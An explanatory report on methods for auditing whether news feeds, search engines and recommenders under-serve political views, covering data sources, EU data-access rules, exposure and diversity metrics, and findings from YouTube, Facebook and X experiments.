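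Researchers also find it hard to tell from a scripted account what the recommender causes. Suppose an account accepts every suggestion, and 30% of the videos it plays are strongly partisan. A person with the same history who ignored the suggestions might have picked 40%, so the 30% alone doesn't show that the recommender is biased. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that studies of real people's viewing have the opposite problem, because they record what people watched but not what the recommender offered them.

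### Copying a real person, then stopping

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to solve both problems by giving scripted accounts the histories of real people. They selected 125 people's YouTube histories from records of 87,988 Americans' desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 93 contained a lot of far-right videos and 32 were almost entirely centrist.

For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule for 60 videos instead. One always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked a sidebar suggestion at random, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

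The accounts that relied on recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the account that kept copying the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. In another experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist's history. The sidebar suggestions became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

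This is good evidence that YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 did not, on average, pull these viewers towards more extreme videos than they already watched. However, YouTube had probably suggested some of the videos in their histories. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone leaves every choice to the recommender, but not what they would watch if YouTube had no recommender.

Whether YouTube under-served far-right channels depends on whose viewing is the baseline. It recommended these channels less than their heaviest viewers watched them. But only about 1% of the viewing histories in the wider sample were mostly far-right, so compared with everyone's viewing, the same recommendations may have given the channels plenty of exposure.

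Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how YouTube responded. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, and the researchers gave each video its channel's political score. The results also can't establish how YouTube's recommender behaved before the company changed it in 2019, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old version.

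### Recording what real people see

A browser extension can save the posts or search results that a volunteer sees during ordinary use. Robertson and colleagues used one to study Google results, and Epstein and colleagues did the same for X. Because the accounts, habits and followed outlets are real, researchers don't have to guess how a typical reader behaves.

A desktop browser extension that records volunteers' feeds misses what they read in phone apps. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and some may behave differently because they know the software is recording them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that heavy viewers of extreme content are rare and unlikely to volunteer. If a view has only a small, distrustful following, a study of volunteers could easily miss the readers whose feeds contain it.

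People can also download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers, which is called data donation. According to the European Research Council, Damian Trilling's team collects information about news use this way. Donated records can include activity on phones, but they contain only what the platform put in the file, which may leave out stories the person scrolled past.

### Changing feeds at random

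Recording a feed can show that it under-serves a source, but usually not whether ranking is responsible. Wang and colleagues used an extension to test the effect of ranking on X in late 2023. They recorded 243 people's feeds for a week without changing them. For the second week, the extension restricted each person to either the ranked or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and for the third week it switched them to the other.

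Each person saw both timelines, so differences in whom people followed could not explain the results. About half the participants were using each timeline in any given week, so a big news story that week would affect both. With more than 800,000 tweets, Wang and colleagues could compare the timelines in detail. They found that the ranked timeline contained less news, but that its news came from less extreme sources.

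Such an experiment measures the effect of replacing one whole feed with another, so it can't identify which part of the ranking caused the effect. A week may also be too short for participants to change whom they follow, and they could still open the unaltered feed on their phones.

Platforms can run much larger experiments. Twitter kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on chronological timelines, and Meta worked with academics to assign Facebook and Instagram users to different feeds. Few researchers get to work with a platform in this way, and Wang and colleagues note that critics question how independent these partnerships are.

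### Six months inside a news app

Platform logs can cover everyone who uses a service, including people who would never install an extension. Park's six months of logs included 1,583 profiles, 17,512 clicks and 95,143 recommendations. The app prepared a ranked list of about 20 articles for a user on a given day. Park checked how often the articles people clicked were on their own lists for that day.

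Lists were available for 11,440 of the clicks, and the clicked article was on the list 11.29% of the time. Some of these matches would happen by chance. For example, if all users' lists on one day contained 200 different articles in total, a random list of 20 would include any given one of them 10% of the time. Park calculated this chance for every click, counting it as zero if the article was on nobody's list, and got an average of 9.13%.

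| Part of the list | Contained the clicked article | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 3.28% | 2.27% |
| Top 5 | 4.99% | 3.41% |
| Top 10 | 7.76% | 5.60% |
| Top 20 | 11.05% | 8.66% |
| Whole list | 11.29% | 9.13% |

The difference for the whole list is about 2.2 percentage points, or roughly 250 clicks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The lists were somewhat better than chance at including what people read, especially near the top, but much of that may be due to popularity. Lists of the same length containing the articles the app recommended most often to other users would have included the clicked article 9.52% of the time.

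The 11.29% is a share of clicks, so it doesn't measure what proportion of recommendations readers ignored. Most clicks came from headline sections, category pages and other parts of the app. An audit of the recommendation lists alone would miss most of the ways this app influences what people read.

The logs also can't show whether anyone saw a list, or whether the app produced it before or after the click. The data come from one app, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The logs include each article's category and publisher but no label for its political position, so the audit can't show whether the app under-served conservatives, progressives or anyone else. Park released the code and summary tables, but only authorised staff had access to the raw logs, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

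### A hundred stories and five clicks

When a reader clicks on only a few stories, their choice of categories can look narrow, as can their choice of publishers. Suppose a feed shows 100 stories, ten from each of ten categories, and the reader clicks on three about politics, one about sport and one about business. A common concentration index adds up the squares of the categories' shares, so it equals 1 if every story is in one category and is lower when the stories are more spread out.

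| Stories | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| All 100 displayed | 0.10 |
| Five chosen at random from the 100, on average | 0.27 |
| The reader's five clicks | 0.44 |

Comparing the five clicks with everything displayed gives a gap of 0.34, but this makes the reader's preferences look stronger than they are, because even five clicks in five different categories would score 0.20. Count matching corrects for this by drawing five of the displayed stories at random, calculating their index, and repeating this many times. The average is 0.27, so the corrected gap is 0.17, half the original.

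A single reader's result is still weak evidence, because someone who clicked at random would score 0.44 or more about 7% of the time. Researchers need to average the corrected gap over many readers to find out whether clicks are really more concentrated than exposure.

Park used 300 random draws for each user. Before matching, the average gap between recommendations and clicks was 0.288 on a scale of how evenly stories were spread across categories. After matching, it was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten. Most of the apparent narrowing came from comparing a large number of stories with a small one.

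The concentration index gave a different result. Among 251 users with enough data, clicks were more concentrated than an equal number of recommendations, scoring 0.082 higher (confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101). That is about the difference between clicks spread evenly over three categories and over four.

So there was some real concentration, but count matching can't show how much of it came from readers' preferences and how much from the choice of stories in the headline sections. To find that out, Park would have needed a record of everything each section displayed.

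### Who is allowed to see the data?

Outside researchers used to get a lot of data directly from platforms. But X ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to some of this data.

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. A newspaper's own site or a small news app would normally fall below the threshold, so researchers can't use the Act to obtain its logs.

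Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, such as posts and their like counts. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public debate and human rights. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that applicants don't have to belong to a university or live in the EU.

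Article 40(4) covers data that aren't public, which could include records of what people's feeds displayed. Applicants must belong to a research organisation. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve them and, if it does, orders the platform to provide the data. For most large platforms, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A publisher that suspects a feed is under-serving it presumably can't apply, because it has a commercial interest in the answer, so it would need an independent researcher to investigate.

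Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that it failed on five of seven counts, including data security and the reasons for wanting particular data. The applicants couldn't establish that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in the wrong language.

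They accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators had published much guidance and treated the application like one for a research grant. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible but favours large institutions. A study of several platforms also needs a separate application for each.

Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September they still hadn't approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes from a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

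Researchers have had more success getting access to public data, but results vary by platform. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a copy of a July 2026 WIRED story, gives figures from a German project that tracks applications. Of 46 applications, platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their cases voluntarily, so the true rates could be quite different.

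### What the official data leave out

Approved researchers may still get incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test that used scripted accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to the accounts, then looked for the same posts in the companies' official research tools.

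Meta's tool excludes accounts with too few followers, and that rule alone removed 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser with a post. Much of the information missing from the two tools concerned the companies' own decisions, such as whether they had labelled a post or reduced its reach.

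These gaps are particularly serious for research on under-serving. The follower threshold in Meta's tool excludes many of the least familiar sources, so a study that relied on the tool could badly misjudge how much exposure they got. Without a record of when a platform reduced a post's reach, researchers also can't easily tell whether few people liked the post or the platform held it back.

Scripted accounts therefore remain useful for checking official data, but platforms have often banned the automated collection they require. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to provide free access, process applications faster and state that its terms don't forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan and must be independently audited.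 Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what appears in users' feeds, because X could approve every application and still provide only part of what people see.

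## How is bias in a ranked list measured?

To measure bias from a record of what a feed displayed, researchers have to label each story, decide how much each position in the list counts, and calculate how far the result is from the baseline. Two teams can make different choices at each step and get very different numbers from the same feed.

### Labelling outlets

Labelling outlets rather than articles takes the least work. Some researchers infer an outlet's lean from its audience, as Robertson and colleagues did from Twitter shares in their study of Google Search. Nobody has to read the articles, but the score reflects who likes an outlet rather than what it publishes. A newspaper known for its hunting and country music coverage could get a conservative score without taking a position on anything.

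Other researchers use ratings from organisations such as AllSides, which places American outlets on a scale from left to right, and often apply an outlet's rating to each of its articles. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) brought together many datasets for training software to detect political lean, but only two of them had labels for individual news articles. Every article in one large news collection had a political label, but when the researchers checked the articles that their software had classified as non-political, most had nothing to do with politics.

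Researchers can also label some of an outlet's articles and use those labels to determine its lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which examines the text used to train language models, counts an outlet as left-leaning if it has more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, ignoring neutral ones. Under that rule, an outlet with 960 neutral articles, 21 left-leaning and 19 right-leaning gets the same label as one that publishes only left-wing opinion.

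Small samples add random error. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), a language model judged summaries of five articles from each outlet, and the majority judgment became the outlet's label. Suppose 60% of an outlet's political articles lean left and 40% lean right. Even if the model judges every article correctly, there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five lean right and the outlet gets the wrong label.

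An accurate label for an outlet can still be wrong for many of its articles. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, whose coverage may look neutral overall but lean Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment. If a recommender showed one reader only the Journal's immigration stories and another only its environment stories, an audit that counted outlets would find no difference between the two feeds.

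### Labelling articles

Wang and colleagues' tool uses a language model to label the tone and political lean of individual articles from ten publishers. People check the labels, but they see the model's answer first and judge whether it is reasonable. This catches obvious mistakes, though reviewers probably accept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Different models can label the same article differently. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) used three models to label war coverage as left, centre or right. Two of them labelled a Guardian article about the Sami people's efforts to save their language in Russia as left, and the third labelled it as centre. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more often. But agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, because there is no authoritative answer to compare them with. *Left, Right,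 or Center?* (2026), which tested language models on 12,000 political articles, treats its existing labels as a reference scheme and not as the truth.

Human raters also disagree about which view a page supports. In *Bias or Balance?* (2026), Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski had students judge web pages that Google and Bing returned for 38 political questions before the 2024 European elections. Five students labelled each page as supporting a statement, opposing it or neutral. Their agreement was 0.158, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The majority label for each page is more reliable than one student's opinion, but different students rated the two search engines' pages, so some of the difference between Google and Bing could come from the raters.

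Training and discussion can help raters agree much more. For *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results* (2023), Draws, Roy and colleagues had six experts rate pages on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting a position. After the experts discussed their disagreements about 30 pages and revised their ratings, their agreement reached 0.90 on a similar measure. That figure is inflated because it comes from pages they had already discussed. Each of the remaining 943 pages had only one rater.

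Random labelling errors tend to make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose view B accounts for 40% of the pool but only 20% of the feed, and a classifier identifies each side correctly 80% of the time. It will label 44% of the pool and 32% of the feed as view B, so a true gap of 20 percentage points will be measured as 12. Systematic errors can create a gap where none exists. If a classifier mistakes calm conservative articles for neutral ones, a feed that favours calm articles will seem to under-serve conservatives.

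### Counting the top of the list more heavily

Once the stories have labels, the simplest way to measure exposure is to count the stories for each view. For example, a feed of five stories might be drawn from a pool in which 60% of stories support view A and 40% support view B. If the feed has three stories for A and two for B, it matches the pool exactly by count, even when both stories for B are at the bottom.

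A rank discount gives less weight to places further down the list. A common choice is 1/log₂(1 + rank), where log₂(x) is the power to which 2 must be raised to get x. First place gets a weight of 1/log₂(2) = 1, and third place gets 1/log₂(4) = 0.5.

| Rank | View | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 |
| 2 | A | 0.631 |
| 3 | A | 0.500 |
| 4 | B | 0.431 |
| 5 | B | 0.387 |
| Total | | 2.948 |

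A view's exposure share is the sum of its stories' weights divided by the total weight of all stories in the list. View B's exposure share is (0.431 + 0.387)/2.948, or 27.7%, which is about 12 percentage points below its share of the pool.

View B's share depends on the discount. With weights of 1/rank, which fall faster, it would be only 19.7%. The best discount is the one that most closely matches how people use the feed. A steep discount suits a phone screen that shows one story at a time, while a gentle one suits a page that shows all five headlines at once.

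These weights estimate how likely people are to see a story, not how much it influences them. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) investigated why biased search rankings can change people's attitudes, and its results suggest that the order itself may not be responsible. In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to adopt the majority view among the results they examined. If so, rank matters mainly because it affects which results people look at.

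### Measuring the distance from the pool

The gap in percentage points is easy to understand when there are two views, but seven views or fifty outlets produce many gaps, which researchers often want to combine into one number. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does this by comparing the pool and the feed each with the midpoint between them.

The midpoint for each view is the average of its share of the pool and its share of the feed. Dividing the pool's share by the midpoint, taking log₂ of the result and multiplying by the pool's share gives a value for each view, and these values add up to the pool's total. The same calculation with the feed's shares gives the feed's total. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two totals.

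| Step | View A | View B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 0.6000 | 0.4000 | 1 |
| Weighted share of feed | 0.7227 | 0.2773 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 0.6614 | 0.3386 | 1 |
| Pool's share × log₂(pool's share/midpoint) | −0.0843 | +0.0961 | 0.0118 |
| Feed's share × log₂(feed's share/midpoint) | +0.0925 | −0.0800 | 0.0125 |

The average of 0.0118 and 0.0125 is about 0.012. The unit is the bit, because the calculation uses base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

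View B gets nearly a third less exposure than it would if the feed matched the pool, yet the divergence is only 0.012. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the feed and the pool, so moderate gaps produce very small values. Anyone who reports a divergence should therefore also report the exposure shares.

### Measuring concentration among sources

A separate question about sources is whether a few outlets take up most of the space. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares, can measure this for outlets as it does for categories. Suppose one outlet has the first two places in a list of five, and three other outlets have one story each. By count, their shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so the index is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.28. With the logarithmic rank discount, the first outlet's share rises to 55% and the index to 0.37.

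Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally prominent outlets that would produce the same concentration. For this list of four outlets, that number is 3.6 if rank is ignored and 2.7 if it is taken into account.

The index would stay the same if a county news site took a famous newspaper's places in the list. A low score therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar outlets got any exposure. To find that out, researchers have to compare each outlet's share, or the combined share of all small outlets, with the baseline.

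Some studies instead use the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally exposure is divided. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) includes its inverse among the standard measures. The coefficient depends heavily on which outlets the researcher counts. If a feed divides its space equally between two outlets from a pool of 100, the coefficient is 0.98 when the researcher counts the whole pool. If the researcher counts only those two, it is 0, which means perfect equality.

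### Five measures of diversity

A feed can have the same political mix as the pool of articles it draws from but differ in tone or in whose voices readers encounter. In their work on democratic theory, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures to distinguish these differences.

| Measure | What it examines | What it compares the recommendations with |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and difficulty of the text | The reader's own history |
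| Fragmentation | News events covered | Other readers' recommendations |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | The pool |
| Representation | Opinions and perspectives | The pool, or an ideal based on it |
| Alternative voices | Mentions of people from minority groups | The pool |

Calibration and fragmentation are about readers. Good calibration means that a feed resembles what its reader has read before, and high fragmentation means that different people learn about different events. The other three metrics come closer to measuring misrepresentation, since they can show that a feed under-serves a tone, a viewpoint or a group of people.

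Activation measures how emotional the recommended articles are compared with the pool. Each article has a tone score from −1 to +1, and activation ignores the sign, so furious and joyful articles both count as emotional. The original formula subtracts the pool's average from the recommendations' average and halves the result. If the pool averages 0.3 and the recommendations average 0.5, activation is +0.1. A negative result means the feed is calmer than the pool.

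Representation measures the mix of viewpoints, and the target mix depends on the model of democracy. Measuring it requires identifying the opinions in each article, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge is extremely hard even for people. For now, they suggest counting political parties and their spokespeople instead.

Alternative voices is the share of the pool's mentions of people from minority groups that the feed recommends, divided by the same share for everyone else. Suppose the pool mentions people from minority groups 100 times and everyone else 450 times, and the recommendations contain 10 and 90 of those mentions. The shares are 10% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.5, which means that a mention of someone from a minority group is half as likely to be recommended as a mention of anyone else.

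### RADio

These five measures originally had different scales, and all except fragmentation ignored the order of the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rewrote them all in the same form. For each measure, the software calculates two distributions, such as how often each party is mentioned in the pool and in the recommendations. It gives higher-ranked stories more weight and measures the distance between the distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

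RADio normally uses the steeper 1/rank discount, on the grounds that people interact with only a small fraction of the items in a scrolling news feed. It also reports the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has better mathematical properties as a distance, but calls it "JS divergence". With these settings, the five-story example scores 0.19 instead of 0.012. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula and discount.

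Because it uses the common scale, RADio's version of the activation formula shows only that a feed and the pool differ in how emotional they are, while the original formula showed which was more emotional.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on the Microsoft News data from late 2019. They compared four neural-network recommenders with a list of the most-clicked articles and a random selection, using the top ten places in each list.

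| Measure | Four neural recommenders | Most-clicked articles | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.566–0.585 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| Fragmentation | 0.884–0.905 | 0.892 | 0.944 |
| Activation | 0.179–0.184 | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| Representation | 0.123–0.136 | 0.127 | 0.258 |
| Alternative voices | 0.036–0.041 | 0.034 | 0.070 |

As expected, the neural recommenders matched readers' past topics better than the other two methods did. But the random selection differed from the pool in representation about twice as much as the neural recommenders' lists did, even though random selection favours no party. Short lists differ from the pool by chance, but this doesn't explain why the random ones differed more than the others. This is a good reason not to treat a high representation score as proof of bias.

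A high score doesn't prove that a feed is good, either. The researchers imagine a news site that wants a section called "A different perspective" and so looks for large distances from the pool. The random selection would score highest, though they don't regard it as a serious candidate. The earlier paper had already warned that maximising the distance isn't enough. A feed can move away from the pool by ignoring minority opinions as easily as by promoting them.

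The labels are the weakest part of the test. The software measured representation by looking for the names of politicians and parties, so an article attacking a party counted as exposure for it. It treated people as minority voices if it couldn't link them to a Wikipedia page, so most school heads and shopkeepers would count. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this method "largely oversimplified". The data also contain a lot of sport and lifestyle coverage, which the measures weren't designed for. The experiment shows that RADio can distinguish between recommenders, but provides little evidence about whether Microsoft News under-served any political view.

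### One score, several meanings

Later researchers have used RADio for different purposes. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender whose lists are meant to differ from the underlying collection of articles, so it treats large distances as a success, whereas a newspaper that wants to reflect the range of opinion in its collection would treat the same distances as a failure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) states that a score is not good or bad in itself. It also redefines "alternative voices" as the difference between how stories frame an issue in the recommendations and how they frame it in the reader's history, with no reference to minority groups. Two papers can therefore report scores for "alternative voices" that measure unrelated things.

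How finely topics are divided can also change a score. In her doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) measured the distance between recommendations and readers' histories. It averaged about 0.6 with broad topics such as sport, but about 0.8 when the same recommendations were sorted into narrower ones such as American football. Missing categories raise the distance sharply, and a short list is bound to leave out many of the narrow ones.

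Vrijenhoek also points out that RADio can't detect a skewed pool. She suggests using an outside target, such as competitors' output or the parties' shares of seats in government.

### Measuring viewpoints in search results

Research on search engines has produced measures that take more account of each result's position. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) tested several of them on simulated rankings. One, called normalised discounted difference, starts with the first result and moves down the list, calculating at each point the difference between a view's share of the results so far and its share of the whole list. It adds up the sizes of these differences, whether positive or negative, with more weight on the early ones, and divides the total by the largest possible value.

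In the five-story example, view B has none of the first three stories, so it is 40 points short at each of those steps. It is 15 points short after four stories and has caught up after five. The final score is 0.79. If both stories for view B came first, the score would be 1. The ranking that is worst for view B gets the lower score, and neither score shows whether view B gained or lost.

The simulations had the same problem. The researchers ranked 700 imaginary documents, varying the amount of bias in the ranking and repeating each setting 1,000 times. The score averaged 1 when the ranking favoured the minority view as strongly as possible, but only 0.55 to 0.85 when it worked against that view. The smaller the minority, the harder it was to detect unfair treatment. This is a problem for research on unpopular views, where the disadvantaged group is often small.

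The 2023 study with the six expert labellers also tried to show the direction of bias. Draws and colleagues collected the top 50 results from each of two search engines for 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms. Their score averages three components: whether the results favour one side, whether they cover all seven strengths of opinion equally, and whether they give a variety of reasons. The score is positive if the results support the position overall and negative if they oppose it. Of the 30 lists, 24 had positive scores.

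However, a score can suggest a strong bias towards one side when that bias is slight, because its sign comes from the first component alone while its size comes from all three. For "atheism vs theism", one search engine scored −0.32 and the other +0.32, but both were close to neutral on the first component, at −0.07 and +0.03. Most of the 0.32 came from an uneven mix of strengths of opinion and of reasons. Readers can see this because the researchers published the three components separately.

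The researchers' ideal ranking gives every strength of opinion equal space, whatever the mix on the web. This may suit a debate about school uniforms, but they warn that it could cause harm where the evidence clearly supports one answer, as with some medical questions.

A score of zero was also impossible. One result can't represent seven strengths of opinion, so the top of any list looks biased on this measure. Even the most balanced lists the researchers could build from all the results they had collected scored 0.20 on average, compared with about 0.33 for the search engines' own lists. The difference between those two scores is more informative than the distance from zero. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) applies the same idea to news by listing the best achievable scores for each dataset next to the results.

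Measures of similarity can also mislead. For each election question, Schultheiß and colleagues entered the majority position of the search results into an official German website that matches voters with parties. The best match for Google, at 92%, was a single-issue party devoted to research on ageing. The party had answered "neutral" to every question, and most of the search results were neutral too, so the match is hardly evidence that Google promotes it.

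### How large a score could chance produce?

If the five stories in the worked example were in random order, the two stories for view B would be equally likely to take any of ten pairs of places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.012 when they take the last two places, 0.017 when they take the first two, and lower than 0.012 for the other eight pairs. A random order therefore has a two in ten chance of scoring at least 0.012, so a single list with a score of 0.012 is no evidence of a biased ranking.

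| Measure, for two B stories among five | B at ranks 4 and 5 | Average over all ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| View B's exposure compared with the pool | −12.3 points | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.012 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Normalised discounted difference | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The last two measures can't be negative, so random gains and losses don't cancel out. In a five-story feed, normalised discounted difference averages 0.66 even when the order is random, and the fairest possible order scores 0.47. In the simulations with 700 documents, unbiased rankings averaged about 0.08. A researcher who judged five-story feeds by that figure would conclude that almost all of them were badly biased.

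Researchers can solve this problem by comparing a list's score with the scores of many random lists of the same length, much as count matching solves it for clicks. Shuffling the displayed stories tests only their order, so to also test which stories the recommender selected, researchers have to draw the random lists from the whole pool.

Collecting more lists reduces the effect of chance if researchers average view B's exposure across the lists before comparing it with the pool. Random gains and losses then cancel out, and the comparison also shows which side lost exposure. If researchers instead average the divergence of many short lists, the chance component remains.

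Random ordering would put view B last on three mornings in a row only once in 1,000 times. But this assumes the mornings are independent, and one big story could keep view A at the top all week. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole outlets, because articles from the same outlet tend to be alike. Researchers who study feeds could similarly resample whole weeks, so one unusual week doesn't count as seven separate pieces of evidence.

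## What have tests on Facebook and X found?

Facebook's feed ranking reduced people's exposure to news from the other political side, though early estimates of the effect were small. On X in 2023, ranking cut the space for news outlets by more than half and gave more room to conservative posts, even in Democrats' feeds.

### What Facebook's ranking removed

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic studied 10.1 million Americans who had stated their politics on their profiles. They examined about 226,000 stories, shared between July 2014 and January 2015, on subjects such as politics and world affairs. They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it, so a "conservative" story is one shared mainly by conservatives, regardless of its content.

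The table shows how much of the news was cross-cutting, meaning it came from the political side opposed to the reader's. The figures are from *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), Facebook's summary of the research.

| Stories | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
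| Shared by the person's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Displayed in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

The biggest drop in exposure to opposing views comes before the feed ranks anything, because people's friends tend to share their politics. Among stories that friends had shared, a liberal was 8% less likely to see a conservative story than a liberal one. If the feed showed a liberal 24% of the liberal stories, it would show them about 22% of the conservative ones. Conservatives were 5% less likely to see a liberal story than a conservative one.

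Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing stories more than ranking did. That holds for conservatives, who were 17% less likely to click on an opposing story than on an agreeable one after adjusting for its position. The difference was 6% for liberals, slightly less than the effect of ranking. Choice and ranking are hard to separate because Facebook ranked stories partly by which websites a person had clicked on before. Only 9% of American users stated their politics. All three researchers had ties to Facebook, which funded the work.

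*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) describes a later experiment that found clearer evidence of filtering. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third got an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and Slate. Another third got the same offer for conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the National Review, and the rest got no offer. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's software then decided which of the outlets' posts to display, and a browser extension recorded which ones appeared for a smaller group of 1,835 people.

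People saw substantially fewer posts from the outlets they had newly subscribed to if those outlets opposed their politics. Some also used Facebook less, but Levy found that the software itself supplied fewer posts from opposing outlets, even to subscribers. A summary by the American Economic Association contrasts this with cable television, where providers don't cut Fox News programmes for liberals who also watch MSNBC.

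Levy's result is compatible with the earlier one because the two studies used different baselines. Bakshy and colleagues compared the feed with what friends had shared, and people may react to a friend's post for reasons unrelated to politics. Levy compared the feed with posts from outlets that many participants would not have chosen without a prompt and may seldom have clicked on.

Readers did use the opposing news that the feed showed them, so the feed was leaving out news that some of them were willing to read. People offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative outlets went on to visit news sites whose average slant differed by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. Among people who subscribed when offered, opposing outlets narrowed the gap between feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, compared with agreeable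 outlets. Levy found no effect on opinions about political issues.

### Chronological feeds during an election

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Wang and colleagues, who summarise the results, Facebook's ranked feed contained more uncivil language and drew on less moderate sources than the chronological one. People with the ranked feed also engaged with more news, but the researchers detected no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

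In another experiment from the same period, which Li and Gao cite, researchers reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources and again found no measurable change in attitudes. The chronological-feed experiment couldn't show what ranking does to someone who encounters it for the first time, because its participants were already used to a ranked feed. Its result therefore doesn't rule out a political effect from ranking.

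### Twitter before Musk

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its ranking favoured the political right. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) measured amplification, which is how much more likely people are to see a given set of tweets in a ranked timeline than in a chronological one. For comparison, they used the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on chronological timelines. If a senator's tweets reached 3% of people with ranked timelines and 2% of those with chronological ones, ranking would have amplified them by 50%.

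Wang and colleagues report that ranking amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources, but did not amplify the far right or far left. Musk's ownership therefore can't be the only reason for a rightward tilt on X.

The tilt may have mattered less than people's own choice of accounts. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes an audit done during the 2022 midterm elections, just before Musk's changes. Ranking affected how partisan the election content was and how much low-quality information people saw. But these effects were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed left-leaning networks and those that followed right-leaning ones.

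### News outlets lose their place

Two independent experiments in 2023 found that X's ranking showed people much less news. The audit by Wang and colleagues switched 243 people between ranked and chronological timelines. In the chronological week, 3.26% of tweets linked to a news site, and in the ranked week 0.94% did. Participants loaded about 700 more tweets in the ranked week but saw fewer news links.

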